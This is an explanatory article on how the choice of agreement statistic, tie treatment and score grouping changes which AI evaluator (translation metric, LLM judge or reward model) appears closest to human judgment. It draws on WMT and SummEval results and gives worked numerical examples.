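# How the choice of agreement statistic decides which AI evaluator looks closest to human judgment

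## What it means to score an evaluator against people

Companies and researchers increasingly use programs called evaluators to score or compare AI outputs, because human graders are slow and expensive. Meta-evaluation measures how well an evaluator's scores match the scores that people gave to the same outputs. The result is usually a single number, calculated with a formula called an agreement statistic, and people tend to choose the evaluator with the highest number. But there are many agreement statistics, and they can rank different evaluators first on the same data.

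### Three kinds of evaluator

An automatic metric gives one output a numerical score, usually for one task such as translation or summarization. In an example from *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), a system translates the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") as "I don't speak Spanish!", and the metric gives this translation a suitably low score of 25%. Older metrics such as BLEU count the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. Newer ones such as COMET are neural networks trained on human ratings.

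A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted to grade. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 two chatbots' answers to a question about how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. GPT-4 chose the answer that explained interest rates, inflation and employment over one that repeated itself about the money supply, and gave its reasons. Such a judge can also declare a tie or, with a different prompt, grade a single answer.

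The third kind, the reward model, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that developers can use as a training signal for a chatbot. If the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, a good reward model gives "Canberra" a higher number than "Sydney". *RewardBench* (2024) tests whether a reward model scores the chosen answer to each prompt above the rejected one, so guessing would score 50%. *RewardBench 2* (2025) mostly uses one correct answer and three incorrect ones, which lowers the guessing score to 25%.

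All of these programs return confident-looking output whether or not they are good. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare two very similar answers and then swapped their order, it gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in 23.8%. Padding an answer's list with a reworded copy of itself fooled Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 in 91.3% of 23 trials. Those models are long out of date, but in 2025 Lavie and colleagues still found evaluators that were susceptible to fluent text with irrelevant content. This is why researchers conventionally trust a judge only after checking it against human annotations. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) states this convention as a rule.

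Researchers often use this check to choose between evaluators. *GroupToM-Bench* (2026), a test of how models reason about groups of people, compared three candidate judges for its open-ended answers. Experts scored 100 responses without knowing which model had written them. GPT-5's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with the experts' scores, against 0.71 for Qwen3-Max and 0.68 for Gemini-3-pro, and *GroupToM-Bench* adopted GPT-5 because its correlation was the highest. With 100 responses, the sampling error on a correlation of that size is roughly 0.04, so a lead of 0.05 is not large. A different coefficient might also have given a different order.

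### The two tables

The data for meta-evaluation come from N systems (the models under evaluation) and M items (the inputs, such as source sentences, articles or prompts). Each system produces one output for each item, which makes N × M outputs. People score these outputs, and their scores fill a table in which h_ij is the human score for system i on item j. The evaluator scores the same outputs, filling a second table with entries m_ij. With K evaluators, there are K such tables, each compared with the same human table.

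An agreement statistic is a function that takes the human table and one evaluator's table and returns a number. Evaluator A beats evaluator B if A's number is higher. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* that the tables usually cover only a few to a few dozen systems but tens to thousands of items. SummEval, a widely used summarization dataset, has 16 systems and 100 articles.

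For judges that only pick winners, the table instead has one row per pair of outputs, and each cell holds "A", "B" or "tie". You can turn scores into verdicts by comparing them two at a time, but you can't recover the scores from the verdicts, because verdicts don't record the size of the difference.

Many of the best-studied score tables come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Every year teams submit translations of a common test set, people score the translations, and a separate shared task ranks evaluators by how well their scores agree with the human ones. The 2025 edition compared 48 evaluators, twelve of them general-purpose language models, on 16 language pairs, and WMT (2026) lists 21 pairs for the next edition. The organizers publish the score tables, so other researchers can redo the ranking with a different agreement statistic, which is largely why so much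 of the evidence on these statistics concerns translation.

### Where the human scores come from

For most recent WMT data, the human scores come from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which professional translators highlight each error in a translation and label its type and severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) sets out the version developed for WMT, which assigns 1 penalty point to a minor error, 5 to a major one, 0.1 to a trivial punctuation slip, and 25 to a translation too garbled to mark. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment (a sentence or short passage), and the final score is the average over annotators. Later work usually writes the penalties as negative numbers, so that 0 is perfect and higher is better.

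Scores of this kind are often equal. If punctuation errors are left out, the weights and the five-error limit allow one annotator only 20 different totals, and five minor errors count the same as one major error. The bigger cause of equal scores is that good translations have no errors to mark. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, counted pairs of translations of the same segment in the 2022 English–German data and found that 53% had equal MQM scores. In 40% of all pairs, both translations were free of errors. They expect the share of equal scores to grow as translation systems improve.

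Rating many items on a short scale forces ties. If one person rates 16 summaries of an article from 1 to 5, at least 18 of the 120 possible pairs must tie, however evenly the ratings are spread. It is less clear whether such ties mean anything. Gao and colleagues argue that a tie in MQM may deserve trust because an expert checked both translations for errors, whereas two summaries that both earn a 4 may differ by less than the scale can express.

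Preference votes record ties directly. In Search Arena, a site where people compare answers from two search-equipped chatbots, a voter can choose A, B, "both good" or "both bad". In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) analysed 5,103 of these comparisons. A won 1,714, B won 1,761, and the rest, roughly a third, were ties.

Error Span Annotation (ESA), which WMT used for most language pairs in 2025, is a hybrid in which annotators mark errors and then set a slider between 0 and 100. In the 2026 version, they do this with three systems' outputs on screen at once. For a new task on finding translations that need no correction, WMT reduces the same annotations to a yes or no. A segment counts as error-free if it scores at least 85 and has no marked errors.

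### Five kinds of pair

Many agreement statistics work by taking outputs two at a time and asking whether human and evaluator put them in the same order. The answer falls into one of five categories. Here are five translations of the Italian sentence, with MQM-style human scores and the scores of an imaginary evaluator:

| Translation | Human score | Evaluator score |
|---|---|---|
| a. We don't speak Italian. | 0 | 95 |
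| b. We do not speak Italian. | 0 | 95 |
| c. Italian is not spoken by us. | −1 | 80 |
| d. I don't speak Italian. | −5 | 90 |
| e. We don't speak Spanish. | −5 | 80 |

Each category turns up at least once among them:

| Kind of pair | Symbol | Example | Human | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant: same order | C | a and d | a higher | a higher |
| Discordant: opposite orders | D | c and d | c higher | d higher |
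| Tied only for the human | T_h | d and e | equal | d higher |
| Tied only for the evaluator | T_m | c and e | c higher | equal |
| Tied for both | T_hm | a and b | equal | equal |

A pair counts as concordant or discordant only if neither side has a tie. Five outputs make ten pairs. The other five pairs here are all concordant, so C = 6 and the remaining four counts are 1 each. The five counts always add up to the total number of pairs.

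Evaluators differ widely in how often they give two translations the same score. In the 2022 English–German data, Deutsch and colleagues found that COMET-22, which outputs long decimals, tied 1.3% of pairs. GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 for a quality score and tends to get back one of a few round numbers, tied 69.6%. Any rule about ties will therefore affect these two evaluators very differently, even if they are equally good at telling a better translation from a worse one.

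### Four choices inside one figure

A sentence such as "the judge agrees with humans 82% of the time" depends on at least four decisions. One is which coefficient to use. A Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, while a rank correlation compares only their order. Another is how to treat ties. In the example above, a formula that counts only concordant pairs as successes gives the evaluator 6 out of 10, and one that also credits the shared tie gives it 7.

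The grouping determines which scores are compared with each other. A researcher can pool every output, compare only outputs for the same item, compare only outputs of the same system, or average each system's scores and compare the averages. Gao and colleagues ranked 32 evaluators on SummEval under all twelve combinations of three coefficients and four groupings. No two combinations gave the same ranking, and changing the grouping altered the rankings more than changing the coefficient did.

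Finally, the score depends on which pairs or labels are left out. Dropping every pair that contains a tie raises the imaginary evaluator's score to 6 out of 7. In *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots, two language-model judges gave the same verdict on 66% of comparisons when ties counted as a verdict, and on 82% when comparisons that either judge called a tie were excluded. Refusals and "cannot assess" verdicts raise the same problem. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on language-model judges and found that some exclude such cases and others merge them into a valid label, but almost none present this as a deliberate choice.

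These choices matter because they can change how evaluators rank against each other. In the 2025 WMT results for language pairs with reference translations, GPT-4.1 shared first place at judging which translation system is better overall, while YiSi-1, a 2019 metric that compares a translation's meaning with that of a reference, was in the fourth rank group. At judging which of several translations of the same segment is better, YiSi-1 came first and GPT-4.1 fell to the eighteenth group. In a reversal like this, one evaluator beats another under one agreement statistic and loses to it under another on the same data, so it is unclear which result to believe.

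How an evaluator should be scored against people depends partly on what it is for. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) proposes ranking evaluators by how much human scoring they would save if people scored a sample of outputs and the evaluator scored the rest. The formula squares a correlation, so an evaluator whose scores consistently run opposite to human scores can do well on it. That is reasonable for a team that has human scores to correct with, but a team that used such an evaluator alone would favor the outputs people rate worst.

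Whichever statistic a meta-evaluation uses, its "most aligned" evaluator is only the one that agrees most with the human scores somebody collected. Those scores are noisy. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) puts agreement between pairs of MQM annotators at about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, which is better than other rating methods achieve. The scores also depend on who did the scoring. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-score Chinese–English outputs from WMT 2020 that crowd workers had already rated. The crowd had ranked one human translation last of nine, but the professionals ranked it second of ten, behind another human translation. The new scores also changed which automatic metrics looked best, even though the translations and the metrics' own scores had not changed.

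## Correlation coefficients and how scores are grouped

Most meta-evaluations report one of three correlation coefficients: Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ (rho) or Kendall's τ (tau). Each takes a list of human scores h_1, …, h_n and a list of evaluator scores m_1, …, m_n for the same n outputs, and returns a number from −1 to 1. The three define agreement differently, so different evaluators can rank first depending on which one is used. Researchers also choose which scores go into the lists, and that choice can reverse a ranking.

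### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Pearson's r measures how closely the two lists follow a straight line:

r = Σ (h_k − h̄)(m_k − m̄) / √[ Σ (h_k − h̄)² × Σ (m_k − m̄)² ]

h̄ and m̄ are the averages of the two lists, and the sums run over all n outputs. An output increases the numerator if the human and the evaluator both score it above average or both score it below, and the increase is larger when the scores are further from their averages. The denominator scales r so that it equals 1 when the points fall exactly on an upward-sloping line. Converting an evaluator's scores from a 0–1 scale to a 0–100 scale leaves r unchanged, but stretching only the top of the scale changes it.

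Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of scores. If there are no ties, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_k² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d_k is the difference between the human's rank and the evaluator's rank for output k.

Kendall's τ looks at pairs of outputs. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

and C + D is the total number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2. It is easy to translate into a percentage: a τ of 0.6 means that the evaluator orders 80% of the pairs correctly and 20% incorrectly.

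Suppose that people score six outputs, and two imaginary evaluators score them too:

| Scores | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Noisy evaluator | 16 | 14 | 36 | 34 | 56 | 54 |
| Curved evaluator | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 |

Each of the noisy evaluator's scores is six points from the human score, which swaps three neighboring pairs in the ranking. The curved evaluator gets the order right, but each of its scores is three times the one before, so a plot of its scores against the human scores is far from a straight line.

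| Coefficient | Noisy evaluator | Curved evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.83 | 1 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.60 | 1 |

The noisy evaluator scores higher on Pearson, while the curved one scores higher on the other two coefficients. Deutsch and colleagues make the same point with two hypothetical evaluators, and advise measuring both Pearson and Kendall when linearity and correct ordering matter.

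There is a fair case for caring more about order. Taking logarithms would straighten the curved evaluator's scores and raise its Pearson correlation to 1, but no such rescaling would undo the noisy evaluator's swaps. But rank coefficients ignore the size of a mistake. Swapping two neighbors in the ranking lowers the coefficient by the same amount whether people scored them 50 and 51 or 10 and 90, even though the 50 and the 51 may differ only because of noise in the human scores.

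This second consideration once decided WMT's choice of statistic. According to Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn's *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), the early metrics tasks ranked evaluators by Spearman's ρ between their scores for whole translation systems and the human scores. Many systems were nearly equal in quality, and Spearman harshly penalized any evaluator that ordered those systems differently from the humans. WMT switched to Pearson in 2014, which solved this problem but introduced another.

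### Outliers

Because Pearson multiplies distances from the average, a single extreme point can dominate it. Suppose four outputs have human scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and evaluator scores 2, 4, 1, 3. Pearson, Spearman and Kendall are all exactly 0. If we add one excellent output that both human and evaluator score 20, Pearson rises to 0.98, Spearman to 0.5 and Kendall to 0.4. Some increase is justified, because the evaluator correctly placed the new output above the other four. But its scores for those four are still uncorrelated with the human scores, and the Pearson correlation of 0.98 doesn't show that. In a similar case from Deutsch and colleagues, adding the point (100, 100) to their noisy evaluator's data produces a Pearson correlation of 0.99, against 0.82 for Kendall.

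In the 2019 WMT data, the extreme points were whole systems. The organizers reported that leading metrics correlated very well with human scores across all systems, but that for seven of 18 language pairs the correlation fell towards zero, or below it, as they narrowed the comparison to the best four. Mathur and colleagues tested whether metrics were failing on good translations by sliding a window of fixed size up the ranking, from the worst systems to the best. They found no consistent link between correlation and quality, and the correlations were unstable when the window held four systems. On German–English, BLEU and chrF, a metric that counts shared character sequences, correlated perfectly with human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth, but had a correlation of −1 for the top four.

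The high correlations across all systems turned out to be a more serious problem. Some language pairs included one or two systems that were far worse than the rest, and most metrics could spot those. Mathur and colleagues flagged such systems with a rule that uses medians, because an outlier distorts the mean and standard deviation that would otherwise serve to detect it. For systems with human scores s, they calculated

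z = (s − median) / (1.483 × median distance from the median)

and removed any system with z above 2.5 or below −2.5. They then recalculated Pearson's r. In the table below, YiSi-2 is a version of YiSi that compares the translation with the source sentence instead of a reference.

| Language pair | Systems removed | Metric | r, all systems | r, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 2 of 22 | YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
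| English–German | 2 of 22 | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | 2 of 22 | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Kazakh–English | 2 of 11 | chrF | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Kazakh–English | 2 of 11 | BLEU | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Gujarati–English | 1 of 11 | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| English–Russian | 1 of 12 | YiSi-2 | −0.77 | 0.13 |

With outlier systems removed, YiSi-2's correlation on English–German fell from 0.92 to about zero, and BLEU no longer appeared nearly equal to YiSi-1. On Kazakh–English, chrF beat BLEU when all the systems were included but clearly lost to it without the two outliers. Only nine systems remained, so this difference needs caution, but in Mathur and colleagues' significance tests on those nine, at least one other metric significantly beat chrF and none significantly beat BLEU. The ranking also reversed on French–German, where TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into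 the reference, led BLEU by 0.89 to 0.87 across ten systems but trailed it by 0.67 to 0.85 across the remaining seven.

Researchers should not always delete outliers, because doing so can hide an evaluator's mistakes. On English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a bad system, and deleting that system removes the evidence of YiSi-2's worst mistake. Mathur and colleagues looked for outliers only in the human scores, since a point that is unusual only because the human and evaluator scores disagree is evidence against the evaluator. They recommend removing outliers before calculating Pearson's r, but warn that reporting only the correlation without outliers is not ideal in cases like this one. It is sensible to publish the correlations with and without outliers, preferably with a scatter plot.

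The metrics in that study are old, but the arithmetic applies to any set of scores with a long tail, including MQM scores for individual translations. Suppose 99 translations average −2 with a standard deviation of 2. Their squared distances from the average add up to 396. One garbled translation with a score of −25 adds about 524, more than all the others together. Pearson then mostly measures whether the evaluator caught the garbled one. This may suit a team that mainly wants to catch very bad translations, but it is of very little use for choosing between two decent ones.

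### Four ways to group the scores

There are four common ways to build the lists h and m from the two tables with N systems and M items. In the formulas, c stands for any of the three coefficients. The names in the last two columns conflict, so it helps to know them.

| Grouping | Formula | Name in Gao and colleagues | Name in Deutsch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | c over all N × M pairs (h_ij, m_ij) | Global level | No grouping |
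| Per item | (1/M) Σ_j c_j, with c_j over the N outputs for item j | Input level | Group by item |
| Per system | (1/N) Σ_i c_i, with c_i over the M outputs of system i | Item level | Group by system |
| System averages | c over N pairs of averages, (1/M) Σ_j h_ij and (1/M) Σ_j m_ij | System level | System level |

Gao and colleagues therefore use "item level" to mean the per-system grouping, while "segment level" in the translation literature can mean any of the first three rows. WMT ranked evaluators per item for most of its history, pooled the scores in 2021, and used all three segment-level groupings in 2022.

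Each grouping suits a different use. When a program picks the best of several answers to one prompt, as in best-of-n selection, only comparisons within an item matter. When an editor wants to know which of a system's thousand translations need checking, the evaluator has to compare outputs for different items, and the per-system grouping measures how well it does this. A pooled correlation measures both kinds of comparison together, with all scores on a common scale. For a company deciding which of two models to release, system averages matter.

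System averages usually produce much higher correlations than the other groupings, largely because averaging cancels noise. For example, systems' true quality might vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, with human scores that measure it exactly and an evaluator that adds a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points to each output's score. For a single item, the correlation across systems would be about 2/√(4 + 100), or 0.20. Averaging the evaluator's scores over 400 items would shrink the error's standard deviation to 0.5 points and raise the correlation to about 2/√(4 + 0.25), or 0.97, although the evaluator would be no better at scoring any one output.

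Gao and colleagues report such gaps in real data, averaging results over 30 datasets, most of them for summaries, stories, dialogue and text generated from data. GPT-4-Turbo, prompted once per output for a rating from 1 to 5, had a correlation with human scores of 0.92 on system averages but only 0.31 within systems. For COMET, the two figures were 0.73 and −0.01. Only one of the 30 datasets was for translation, so these results are weak evidence about COMET as a translation metric. They do show that an evaluator can look useful for comparing systems but have no value for ranking a single system's outputs.

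Averaging scores by system also leaves very few data points. With 16 systems, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.9 runs from about 0.73 to 0.97, a range that includes the correlations of most evaluators anyone would want to compare.

### What a pooled correlation mixes together

Most systems will make errors when translating a long legal sentence, but not when translating "Good morning". An evaluator can therefore get a high pooled correlation by detecting which items are hard to translate, even if it can't tell a good translation of an item from a bad one.

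Let h̄_j be the average human score for item j across systems, m̄_j the evaluator's average for the same item, and h̄ and m̄ the averages over everything. The pooled covariance, which is the top of Pearson's fraction divided by the number of outputs, is

Cov = (1/NM) Σ_j Σ_i (h_ij − h̄)(m_ij − m̄)

Split each distance into the output's distance from its item's average and that item's distance from the overall average:

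h_ij − h̄ = (h_ij − h̄_j) + (h̄_j − h̄)

Do the same for m and multiply out. This gives four products. Two of them multiply a within-item distance by a between-item distance, and these vanish, because the distances from an item's average always add up to zero within that item. What remains is

Cov = (1/M) Σ_j (h̄_j − h̄)(m̄_j − m̄) + (1/NM) Σ_j Σ_i (h_ij − h̄_j)(m_ij − m̄_j)

The sum before the plus sign is the between-item part. It depends only on item averages, so it measures whether the human and the evaluator agree about which items tend to get good outputs. The sum after the plus sign is the within-item part, which measures whether they agree about which system handled a given item better.

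Variances split in the same way. Write b_h for the share of the variance in human scores that lies between items, and b_m for the evaluator's share. Then

r_pooled = r_between × √(b_h b_m) + r_within × √[(1 − b_h)(1 − b_m)]

where r_between is the correlation of the item averages and r_within is the correlation of the distances from them. If half of the variance lies between items on both sides, an evaluator that detects difficulty perfectly and nothing else scores 0.5. So does one that compares outputs for the same item perfectly and has no idea about difficulty.

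Gao and colleagues mention a fifth possible grouping, which averages each item's scores across systems and correlates those averages. They leave it out because it may reflect only how difficult the inputs are and so has no significance for evaluation. But this correlation is r_between, which is a component of every pooled Pearson correlation.

Here is an example with four systems and three items. Each cell lists the scores for systems 1 to 4 in order.

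| Item | Human | Difficulty evaluator | Quality evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 11, 12, 13, 14 |
| Medium | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 12, 14, 11, 13 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Easy | 21, 22, 23, 24 | 22, 24, 21, 23 | 11, 12, 13, 14 |

The difficulty evaluator puts every item at the right general level but shuffles the systems in a way that has no correlation with quality. The quality evaluator always puts the four systems in the right order, but the general level of its scores has no correlation with the difficulty of the item. Pearson's r comes out as follows:

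| Grouping | Difficulty evaluator | Quality evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Per item | 0 | 1 |
| Per system | 1 | 0 |
| System averages | 0 | 1 |

The item averages are 2.5, 12.5 and 22.5, so the human scores have a between-item variance of 66.7 and a within-item variance of only 1.25. About 98% of the variance is between items, and the difficulty evaluator gets credit for nearly all of it. In real data, the between-item share is smaller. Grouping scores by system doesn't help, because each system's outputs still cover both easy and hard items.

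Kendall's τ has the same weakness for a different reason. A pooled τ covers every possible pair of outputs. With N outputs for each of M items, the share of pairs that belong to the same item is (N − 1)/(NM − 1), or roughly one in M. In the 2022 English–German data, Deutsch and colleagues counted 169 million pairs, of which 120,000 compared two translations of the same sentence. That is fewer than one in a thousand, so a pooled τ would barely change if an evaluator got all of them wrong.

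*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) proposes Pairwise Difference Pearson, which correlates the differences between scores for the same item instead of the scores themselves. Subtracting one output's score from another's removes whatever the item added to both, so the statistic excludes variation between items but, like Pearson, still reflects how far apart scores are.

Pooling has some merit because the differences between items carry useful information. An editor benefits from an evaluator that correctly flags a legal sentence as probably bad, and a fixed cut-off is hard to use when scores mean different things for different items. Each per-item coefficient also rests on very few outputs. Two of the six source datasets in Gao and colleagues' study have only five systems, which gives ten pairs per item, so averaging over items has to smooth out the noise. Pooling becomes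 a problem when someone uses a pooled correlation to choose an evaluator for comparing answers to the same prompt.

### Evaluators that change places

In Deutsch and colleagues' results for WMT 2022, changing only how scores are grouped reverses the order of two evaluators, COMET-QE and GEMBA-GPT-4. COMET-QE is a version of COMET that works without a reference translation, and GEMBA-GPT-4 is a prompted GPT-4 evaluator. The figures below are Kendall's τ, calculated as C − D divided by the number of all pairs, so a tied pair counts in the denominator but adds nothing to the numerator. This lowers GEMBA-GPT-4's score more than COMET-QE's under every grouping, because GEMBA-GPT-4 produces far more ties.

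| Language pair | Evaluator | Pooled | Per system | Per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | COMET-QE | 0.306 | 0.306 | 0.126 |
| Chinese–English | GEMBA-GPT-4 | 0.268 | 0.250 | 0.175 |
| English–German | COMET-QE | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.094 |
| English–German | GEMBA-GPT-4 | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.106 |
| English–Russian | COMET-QE | 0.300 | 0.299 | 0.148 |
| English–Russian | GEMBA-GPT-4 | 0.245 | 0.224 | 0.155 |

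COMET-QE agrees with human scores more closely than GEMBA-GPT-4 in all three language pairs when the scores are pooled or grouped by system, but less closely in all three when they are grouped per item. On Chinese–English, switching to per-item grouping moves COMET-QE from third place to eleventh and GEMBA-GPT-4 from eleventh to fourth. The per-item margins on the other two language pairs are small, and the English–Russian one may well be noise. Since COMET-QE is worse at comparing translations of the same sentence, its pooled lead must come from comparisons between different sentences. It may be better at identifying which sentences the systems translated badly, or its scores may depend on something that merely tends to accompany bad translations, such as length. These figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

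The metric REUSE matches the imaginary difficulty evaluator even more closely. Its pooled τ was positive in all three language pairs, from 0.046 to 0.100, but its per-item τ was negative in all three, from −0.025 to −0.076. Given two translations of the same sentence, it gave the higher score to the worse one slightly more often than to the better one. Deutsch and colleagues also included a dummy evaluator that gives every translation the same score. Its τ is 0 under this formula, so it ranked below REUSE on pooled scores but above it per item.

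The study by Gao and colleagues suggests that such changes are common well outside translation. Besides SummEval, they used five human-scored collections covering translation, stories, dialogue and text generated from data. They split all six by subset and by the quality being rated (coherence or fluency, for example) to get their 30 datasets. They measured how far two combinations of coefficient and grouping agreed by calculating Kendall's τ between the resulting rankings of evaluators. On SummEval, no two combinations agreed fully, and the grouping mattered more than the coefficient. Results on the other collections were similar.

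The fact that no two rankings matched is weaker evidence than it seems, because 32 evaluators form 496 pairs and one swap is enough to make two rankings differ. Also, 18 of the evaluators were near-copies: GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, each run with three rating scales and two sampling settings. Some reordering among them is inevitable and would matter little in practice. The contrast between changing the grouping and changing the coefficient is stronger evidence, because both comparisons included the same near-copies.

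Pearson, Spearman and Kendall summarize the same points in different ways, so they tend to favor the same evaluators unless the data contain outliers or strong curves. Changing how scores are grouped changes the points themselves. Gao and colleagues tested which combinations of coefficient and grouping give the most stable rankings, and Pearson on pooled scores did best. But a statistic can be stable and still reward the wrong ability. They note that earlier work with sentinel evaluators, which lack information needed to do the job properly, indicates that pooling can be unfair.

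Many researchers still treat the choice as a formality. Gao and colleagues found that researchers often follow the convention of related work, and that some don't clearly describe which correlation they used, especially how they grouped the scores. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2025), from the same group, list "ambiguous selections of correlation measures" among the limitations of traditional meta-evaluation. Without a clear description, published figures are hard to compare. On the 2022 English–German data, the evaluator Metric-X had a τ of 0.289 pooled and 0.174 per item. Part of that drop comes from ties in the human scores, which make up 34% of all pairs but 53% of pairs for the same item, and which lower the highest τ that any evaluator could reach. Metric-X beat GEMBA-GPT-4 under both groupings and came first in the per-item ranking. But a reader who saw its per-item figure labeled only "Kendall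 correlation with human scores" and compared it with GEMBA-GPT-4's pooled 0.199 might reasonably conclude that Metric-X was worse.

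## Kendall's tau and tied scores

Kendall's τ has a single formula if no scores are tied. Tied pairs are neither concordant nor discordant, and statisticians and WMT organizers have treated them in at least six ways. The choice of treatment can move an evaluator far up or down a ranking, especially if the evaluator gives many outputs the same score.

### Six formulas

In the formulas, C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs. T_h is the number of pairs tied only for the human, T_m the number tied only for the evaluator, and T_hm the number tied for both. n is the number of outputs, and k is the number of different scores used by the human or the evaluator, whichever uses fewer. Deutsch and colleagues list the years in which WMT used each variant.

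| Variant | Formula | Years at WMT |
|---|---|---|
| τ_a | (C − D) / (C + D + T_h + T_m + T_hm) | none |
| τ_b | (C − D) / √[(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)] | 2021–2022 |
| τ_c | 2(C − D) / [n²(k − 1)/k] | none |
| τ_10 | (C − D − T_m) / (C + D + T_m) | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 |
| τ_13 | (C − D) / (C + D) | 2013 |
| τ_14 | (C − D) / (C + D + T_m) | 2014–2016 |

Maurice Kendall's original version from 1938, τ_a, divides by the total number of pairs, so any tie on either side keeps it below 1. The comparison of COMET-QE with GEMBA-GPT-4 in the previous section used this version. In 1945 Kendall published τ_b, which divides by the geometric mean of the number of pairs that the evaluator separates (gives different scores) and the number that the human separates. τ_b can reach 1 despite ties, but only if both sides tie exactly the same pairs and order the rest the same way.

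Alan Stuart proposed τ_c in 1953 for cases where one side uses more distinct scores than the other. Deutsch and colleagues print its formula without the factor of 2, which SciPy, a Python library widely used for statistics, correctly includes. If an evaluator orders n untied outputs perfectly, then C − D is n(n − 1)/2 and k is n, so the formula gives 1 with the factor and 0.5 without it. The omission affects the printed formula and a small example, but apparently not the full WMT 2022 results, where τ_c is close to τ_a, as it should be when k is large. Omitting the factor wouldn't change any ranking on a single list of outputs, since it halves every evaluator's score.

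The three WMT variants, named here for the year each first appeared, leave out every pair that the human tied. According to Deutsch and colleagues, the organizers in 2010 didn't want to penalize an evaluator for small score differences between outputs that the human had tied. In 2017 the human scores were crowd workers' ratings, and the organizers kept only pairs with a large difference in rating so that they could trust the human ordering. The variants differ in how they treat a pair that the evaluator tied but the human separated. τ_10 counts the tie as an error, τ_13 drops the pair, and τ_14 keeps it in the denominator but scores it zero.

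Accounts of this history conflict. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, the paper that introduced GEMBA, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) write that WMT still counted evaluator ties as errors in 2021 and adopted τ_b only in 2022. They call the older rule "Kendall's Tau-a" and define it as (C − D)/(C + D), with evaluator ties included in D. The formula looks identical to τ_13 and the name is the same as τ_a's, but the rule is τ_10. Comparing Kendall figures from different years therefore requires checking how each one treats ties.

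### A worked example

Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the problem with six outputs and two imaginary evaluators:

| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, h | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Evaluator m1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Evaluator m2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Six outputs make 15 pairs. The human gives outputs 1 to 4 the same score, so six pairs are tied and nine are not. Eight of those nine consist of one of the first four outputs and either output 5 or 6, and the ninth consists of outputs 5 and 6.

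Evaluator m1 ties the same six pairs as the human and orders eight of the other nine correctly. Its only mistake is ranking output 5 above output 6, so C = 8, D = 1, T_hm = 6, and the other two counts are zero. Evaluator m2 correctly orders all nine pairs that the human separated, but it separates the six that the human tied, so C = 9, T_h = 6, and the rest are zero. If an evaluator should match the human's ties, m1 gets one pair wrong and m2 gets six wrong.

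Both comparisons have k = 3 distinct scores, so the denominator of τ_c is 36 × 2/3 = 24. The last column below is for an evaluator that copies the human scores exactly, with C = 9 and T_hm = 6.

| Variant | m1 | m2 | Exact copy of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ_a | 7/15 = 0.47 | 9/15 = 0.60 | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| τ_b | 7/√(9 × 9) = 0.78 | 9/√(15 × 9) = 0.77 | 9/√(9 × 9) = 1 |
| τ_c | 14/24 = 0.58 | 18/24 = 0.75 | 18/24 = 0.75 |
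| τ_10 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 9/9 = 1 | 9/9 = 1 |
| τ_13 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 9/9 = 1 | 9/9 = 1 |
| τ_14 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 9/9 = 1 | 9/9 = 1 |

Five of the six variants score m2 above m1, while τ_b scores m1 higher by less than 0.01. Deutsch and colleagues note that the three WMT variants give m2 the same score as a perfect evaluator. Here, τ_a and τ_c also give m2 the same score as the exact copy. None of the six formulas has T_hm in its numerator, so an evaluator gets no credit for correctly scoring two outputs as equal. Tie-aware pairwise accuracy (acc_eq) gives credit for these ties.

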